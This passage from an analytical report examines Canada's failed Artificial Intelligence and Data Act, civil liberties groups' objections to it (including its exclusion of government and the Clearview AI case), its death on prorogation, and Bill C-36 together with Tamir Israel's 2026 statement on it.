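AIDA's scope was limited partly for constitutional reasons. Parliament has power over interprovincial and international trade, while the provinces are responsible for hospitals, municipal government and most of the administration of justice. A federal law regulating how city police or provincial hospitals use AI would have risked a court challenge. But the constitution did not require section 3(1)'s exclusion of federal institutions such as the RCMP, because Parliament can regulate them and already does so in the Privacy Act.

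ISED's guide defends the exclusion of government uses on the grounds that government works in a different legal setting, with stricter human rights obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It adds that federal bodies already had to follow the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

The Charter binds government more tightly than it binds companies, but people usually rely on it after something has gone wrong. Someone has to discover that an agency used AI, find a lawyer and go to court. AIDA's duties to assess and test a system would have applied before anyone was hurt.

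The directive comes closer to what AIDA would have required. As it stood in 2023, it covered systems that federal departments used to make administrative decisions about people, or to help officials make them. An example would be software that sorts visa applications. A department had to assess a system's impact before using it, and systems with greater impact needed more safeguards, such as a human decision-maker.

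But the directive did not cover national security systems or provincial and municipal bodies. It also did not cover AI that fed into no administrative decision, which leaves out much police work. Because it is an internal policy, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, can change it without a vote in Parliament. The CCLA had objected to leaving AIDA's definitions to regulations for the same reason.

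Andrey told INDU that the bill created a "double standard", because it would regulate the companies that develop systems for public bodies but not the public servants who operate them. Yet he conceded that extending AIDA to government would not be easy, and said that an official inside ISED was poorly placed to oversee all public-sector AI. With that extension, ISED, a mid-ranking department, would have been auditing the Department of National Defence. The CCLA's demand for wider scope therefore depended on its demand for an independent regulator.

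House of Commons committees cannot adopt amendments that go beyond the scope of a bill the House has already approved in principle. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) warned that amending AIDA to cover government institutions, or to create an adequate independent regulator, would probably break this rule. This was one of the group's reasons for asking the industry committee (INDU) to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 and start again.

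### Clearview AI under AIDA

The CCLA and the ICLMG both cited Clearview AI, an American company that let police search its collection of facial images for matches to a photograph. The ICLMG described the RCMP's use of the service as unlawful and argued that excluding government institutions would allow similar abuses.

AIDA would have applied to Clearview because selling a search service to Canadian police from the United States is international trade. ISED's guide confirms that the law would have covered high-impact systems that companies supplied to police. Clearview's duties would have depended on regulations under the tabled bill, but the amendments would have placed its service in two of the seven high-impact classes, biometric identification and assistance to police.

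Clearview would then have had the same duties as the supplier of the résumé-ranking software, including testing its safeguards and writing a manual for its users, the police. If it ran the service on its own computers, it would probably also have had an operator's duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the commissioner. These duties could have reduced false matches, which facial recognition systems produce more often for members of racialised communities.

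They would have done less about the main objection to Clearview, its collection of images without consent. Consent was a matter for the CPPA, and because AIDA did not count a loss of privacy as harm, a more accurate Clearview might have complied with AIDA while intruding on just as many people. The amendments required measures concerning the data used to build a model but left the content of those measures to regulations. Section 38 would have made it an offence to use personal information in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from an offence. Collecting data without consent broke Canada's existing privacy law for businesses but was not in itself an offence under that law, so section 38 would probably not have applied.

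The police would have had no duties under AIDA's main rules. Section 3(1) exempted the RCMP, and a municipal force would not have been using the service in the course of trade. An officer could have ignored Clearview's manual, searched for the face of a peaceful protester or treated a weak match as proof of identity without breaking those rules. The federal directive probably would not have applied either, because a match that gives an investigator a lead is not an administrative decision.

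Other laws did apply. The Charter covers all police forces, the Privacy Act covers the RCMP, and provincial privacy laws cover most municipal forces. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by using Clearview, but nobody outside the force had been required to check the tool before officers started using it. The CCLA's recommendations could have added such a check for the RCMP if Parliament had also repealed section 3(1) of AIDA. For municipal police, legislation in each province would have been more secure.

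## The bill's death and Israel's comments on what followed

Critics began asking for AIDA's removal from Bill C-27 before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) started studying the bill. AIDA was still in the bill when it died on prorogation in January 2025. Tamir Israel's signed statement on AI law, from June 2026, concerns a different bill, C-36.

### Three joint letters

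On 25 September 2023, 45 organisations, experts and academics published an open letter to François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister. Tech Newsday's *Experts urge changes to proposed Canadian privacy, AI laws before today's hearing* names the CCLA, OpenMedia and the law professors Teresa Scassa and Michael Geist among them. They wanted Parliament to study AIDA separately because they feared that a combined study would give neither AI nor privacy enough attention.

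They also listed minimum changes to AIDA itself, which the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* summarises in five points. They wanted the government to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right, stop giving Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) sole control of AI regulation, and fix the act's poorly defined terms. They also wanted it to consult more people outside industry and extend the rules to the public sector, including security agencies.

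Champagne promised amendments the next day and published the full text two months later, at 38 pages about as long as the original act. On 14 December 2023, more than 25 signatories wrote to INDU instead of the minister. According to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023), they asked the committee to split AIDA from the bill so that the government could redraft it after a full public consultation not run by ISED alone. They objected that the new text had arrived halfway through the hearings, so many witnesses would have no chance to comment on it. The CCLA was among those witnesses because it had already testified.

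The third letter, in April 2024, was again addressed to Champagne. Its signatories asked the government to withdraw AIDA, consult the public and introduce a revised version. Just Peace Advocates' *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024) reports nearly 60 signatories and dates the letter to 24 April, while the Canadian Civil Liberties Association reports 60 and dates it to 25 April.

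The signatories had little else in common. They included Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section, a public-sector union, a marketing association and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, which had published Barry Sookman's critique of AIDA. Sookman and the CCLA wanted opposite changes to the definition of harm, so the signatories would probably have disagreed about what should replace the act.

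The signatories also criticised the federal budget, which set aside C$5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner and C$2 billion to stimulate the AI industry. Comparing these sums shows little because they were for such different purposes. A more useful comparison was with the Privacy Commissioner's office, which received about eight times as much as the new commissioner would have.

Good evidence supported the complaint about consultation. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) report in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that the government held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it. ISED then hosted more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, only nine of them with civil society. The department had consulted widely in 2018, when 580 people took part in discussions about its digital strategy, but that was four years before any federal bill dealt with AI.

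In March 2024, some critics offered a compromise in case INDU pressed ahead. OpenMedia, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), the Privacy and Access Council of Canada and six individuals proposed amendments that would have made the commissioner an independent officer of Parliament and required a parliamentary review every three years. The Hill Times' *Data privacy as a human right must be recognized* reports that Tim McSorley of the ICLMG later said an independent commissioner would address much of his concern about enforcement. The CCLA did not sign the proposal.

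### Prorogation and the reasons for the delay

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as Liberal leader, and the Governor General agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ended Bill C-27 and dissolved the committees, according to the law firm Blakes. INDU was partway through its clause-by-clause review of the bill, according to Mondaq's *Federal privacy reform*. The committee had not rejected AIDA, and the House had not voted on whether to withdraw it.

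Prorogation ended Bill C-27, so its critics did not defeat it directly. Bills on cybersecurity, online harms and elections died at the same time. But Bill C-27 had been with the committee for more than 20 months, and it might have become law before Trudeau resigned if it had moved faster.

Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AIDA's own faults drew so much criticism that the act was delayed until it died. They say ISED could not credibly both promote and regulate AI, consulted too little, relied on public trust it had not earned, and left out workers' rights. Blakes also lists criticisms of AIDA, including its broad scope, its reliance on future regulations and the lack of consultation, but does not say that they caused the bill's failure.

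Brandusescu and Sieber's explanation is plausible, because Champagne rewrote much of AIDA in response to criticism and the committee then had to study a new text. But it is probably incomplete. INDU also had to review a long privacy act and a tribunal act, and committees normally take a bill's clauses in order, which put AIDA last. An earlier federal privacy bill, C-11, contained no AI act and still died when Parliament was dissolved in 2021. It is impossible to know how much sooner INDU would have finished without AIDA.

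### Israel's record on AIDA

No remark by Israel about AIDA was found. He is not quoted in the announcements of the three letters or named among the six individuals behind the March 2024 amendments. The CCLA's comments came from Daniel Konikoff in September 2023 and from Noa Mendelsohn Aviv in April 2024. Konikoff also gave all of the CCLA's testimony to INDU, including the call for a "fundamental rethinking" of AIDA.

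The Canadian Civil Liberties Association lists ten posts under Israel's name between June and December 2025. Their titles concern border and immigration bills, cybersecurity, political parties' use of personal data, a Supreme Court case about Facebook, and facial recognition by American border officials. None mentions AIDA, which had died months earlier.

Israel may still have commented on the act, at CIPPIC or elsewhere. He was still at CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa's technology-law clinic, for part of 2022, the year the government introduced the bill. But nothing in these sources justifies attributing the CCLA's case against AIDA to him.

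### Israel's statement on Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, replacing the federal privacy rules for businesses that Bill C-27 had tried to replace. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association responded the next day with a release that includes a statement by Israel.

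Israel began by accepting that the bill offers "some new protections for our privacy". He first criticized it for letting businesses ignore consent requirements and keep personal data indefinitely if they had "superficially de-identified" it. A company de-identifies data by removing details such as names, but someone may still be able to work out whose data it is. A pharmacy's sales records, for example, might contain no names but still show each customer's birth date and postal code. On Israel's reading of the bill, the pharmacy could use those records without asking its customers and keep them indefinitely.

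The bill does offer some protection. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes a new offence of re-identifying such data, with exceptions for purposes such as security testing. That could deter the pharmacy's staff from looking up a customer, but it would not give customers a say in how the pharmacy used their records or limit how long it kept them. The seriousness of the problem depends on how thoroughly a company must strip the data of identifying details before the looser rules apply.

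His only direct comment on AI is in his second sentence, where he said the bill "offers scant constraints on AI" despite the growing challenges the technology poses to society. He did not say which constraints he wanted, and he did not mention AIDA or call for its return.

Israel also objected that Bill C-36 makes "commercial interests and trade obligations" core considerations in applying the law. He seems to worry that a regulator or court would have to weigh business needs even when deciding how far to protect someone's privacy. The justice department confirms that the bill is meant to promote digital commerce and to balance individuals' interests against organisations' needs, but it presents this balance as a strength. The existing law also recognises business needs, so Israel's objection is strongest if the bill gives them more weight than before.

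Israel ended by saying that Canada deserves "meaningful, not illusory, data safeguards" as the exploitation of data grows.

In the rest of the release, which is unsigned, the CCLA went further than Israel's "scant constraints" and wrote that C-36 lacks "any effective protections against AI systems". It called the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right "purely rhetorical", and said that the right to have data deleted and the ban on some surveillance pricing (setting prices using customers' personal data) largely restate existing law. It welcomed new enforcement powers and a transparency rule for algorithmic decisions, but thought broad exceptions for business weakened them.

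The CCLA also objected to a smaller role for the Privacy Commissioner and said the bill does nothing to make police more open about their growing reliance on data held by private companies. Israel's statement raises neither issue. As the programme's director, he may well agree with both points, but he did not sign the text that makes them.

### Automated decisions and the government's AI strategy

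Bill C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* points out. Its main AI rules concern automated decision systems. Like the privacy part of Bill C-27, it would require organisations to disclose their use of these systems, though Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the threshold is worded differently. Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era* describes the requirements as applying to significant matters affecting individuals.

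If an online lender used software to decide who gets a loan, C-36 could require it to tell people about the software, but the bill contains no duty to test the software or reduce the risk of biased output. Under the amended AIDA, the software would probably have been high-impact, so its supplier would have had to do both. A rejected applicant could still complain under human rights law, but would first need some reason to suspect discrimination.

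According to Digital Watch's *Canada seeks stronger privacy rights through new digital governance law*, the government argues that the current law is more than 25 years old and no longer suited to AI, automated decisions, deepfakes and large-scale collection of children's data. The government says C-36 would give people more control over their data and give organisations clearer rules for responsible innovation. Organisations would also have to assess the risks before sending personal information abroad. These are good reasons to update privacy law, but they do not show that privacy law is enough to regulate AI.

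Bill C-36 is part of *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Solomon tabled the bill. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) reports that the strategy favours targeted legislation for AI risks. The government hopes that stronger privacy protection will increase AI adoption by making people more confident about using it.

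Another June bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, takes the same approach. The government presented it as a way to make social media and AI chatbots safer for children. Solomon could therefore answer Israel that C-36 was never meant to contain all of Canada's AI rules. Targeted laws also avoid the problem AIDA had of defining one category for everything from hiring software to self-driving cars. But they may leave a harmful system uncovered, as could happen with the lender's software.

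According to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), C-36 was still awaiting its second-reading debate in August 2026. At second reading, the House decides whether to approve a bill in principle. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the bill's fate to be decided in the autumn sitting. No later record of a debate or vote on it was found. The House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 178* (2026) shows that the House was still sitting in the same session on 3 December, so prorogation had not ended C-36 as it had ended Bill C-27.

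### Bill C-36 and the CCLA's four objections to AIDA

Neither Israel nor the CCLA mentioned AIDA in the June release. The comparison below of C-36 against the CCLA's four main objections to AIDA is the author's own. The objections were that AIDA did not define high-impact systems, defined harm too narrowly, lacked an independent regulator and excluded government.

The objection about high-impact systems no longer applies, because C-36 does not use the category. But the CCLA wanted Parliament to define these systems so that it could regulate them properly, and C-36 drops both the definition and the duties.

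AIDA did not count a loss of privacy as harm, whereas C-36 would protect personal information directly and recognise privacy as a fundamental right. C-36 would therefore be more useful than AIDA against a company that collected photographs of faces without consent. It would do less about harm to groups, because an AI system can discriminate while using personal information that its operator obtained lawfully.

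The new regulator would be more independent than AIDA's commissioner. C-36 would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, with one member serving as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. That commissioner could investigate complaints and issue notices containing orders and penalties. The commission would review these notices, and some decisions could then go to the Federal Court. The maximum penalties that Gowling WLG lists match the two tiers of fines in AIDA.

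However, the commission would be a step away from what the CCLA asked for on privacy, because it would take over private-sector privacy from the independent Privacy Commissioner, whom the CCLA had wanted to oversee AIDA. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that cabinet would appoint the commission and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. This resembles the conflict of interest that critics saw in AIDA, although a separate commission should be harder for a minister to control than a departmental official.

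C-36 does not address the objection about government. It covers commercial activities, and it would keep existing rules that sometimes let companies give personal information to government institutions without the person's knowledge or consent. One rule applies when an institution identifies its legal authority to obtain the information and says it suspects a link to national security. Department of Justice Canada defends these provisions as limited and points out that the Privacy Act and other laws govern what institutions do with the data. Those laws do not require an agency to test an AI system for bias before using it on the information it receives, which is the kind of check the CCLA wanted AIDA to provide.
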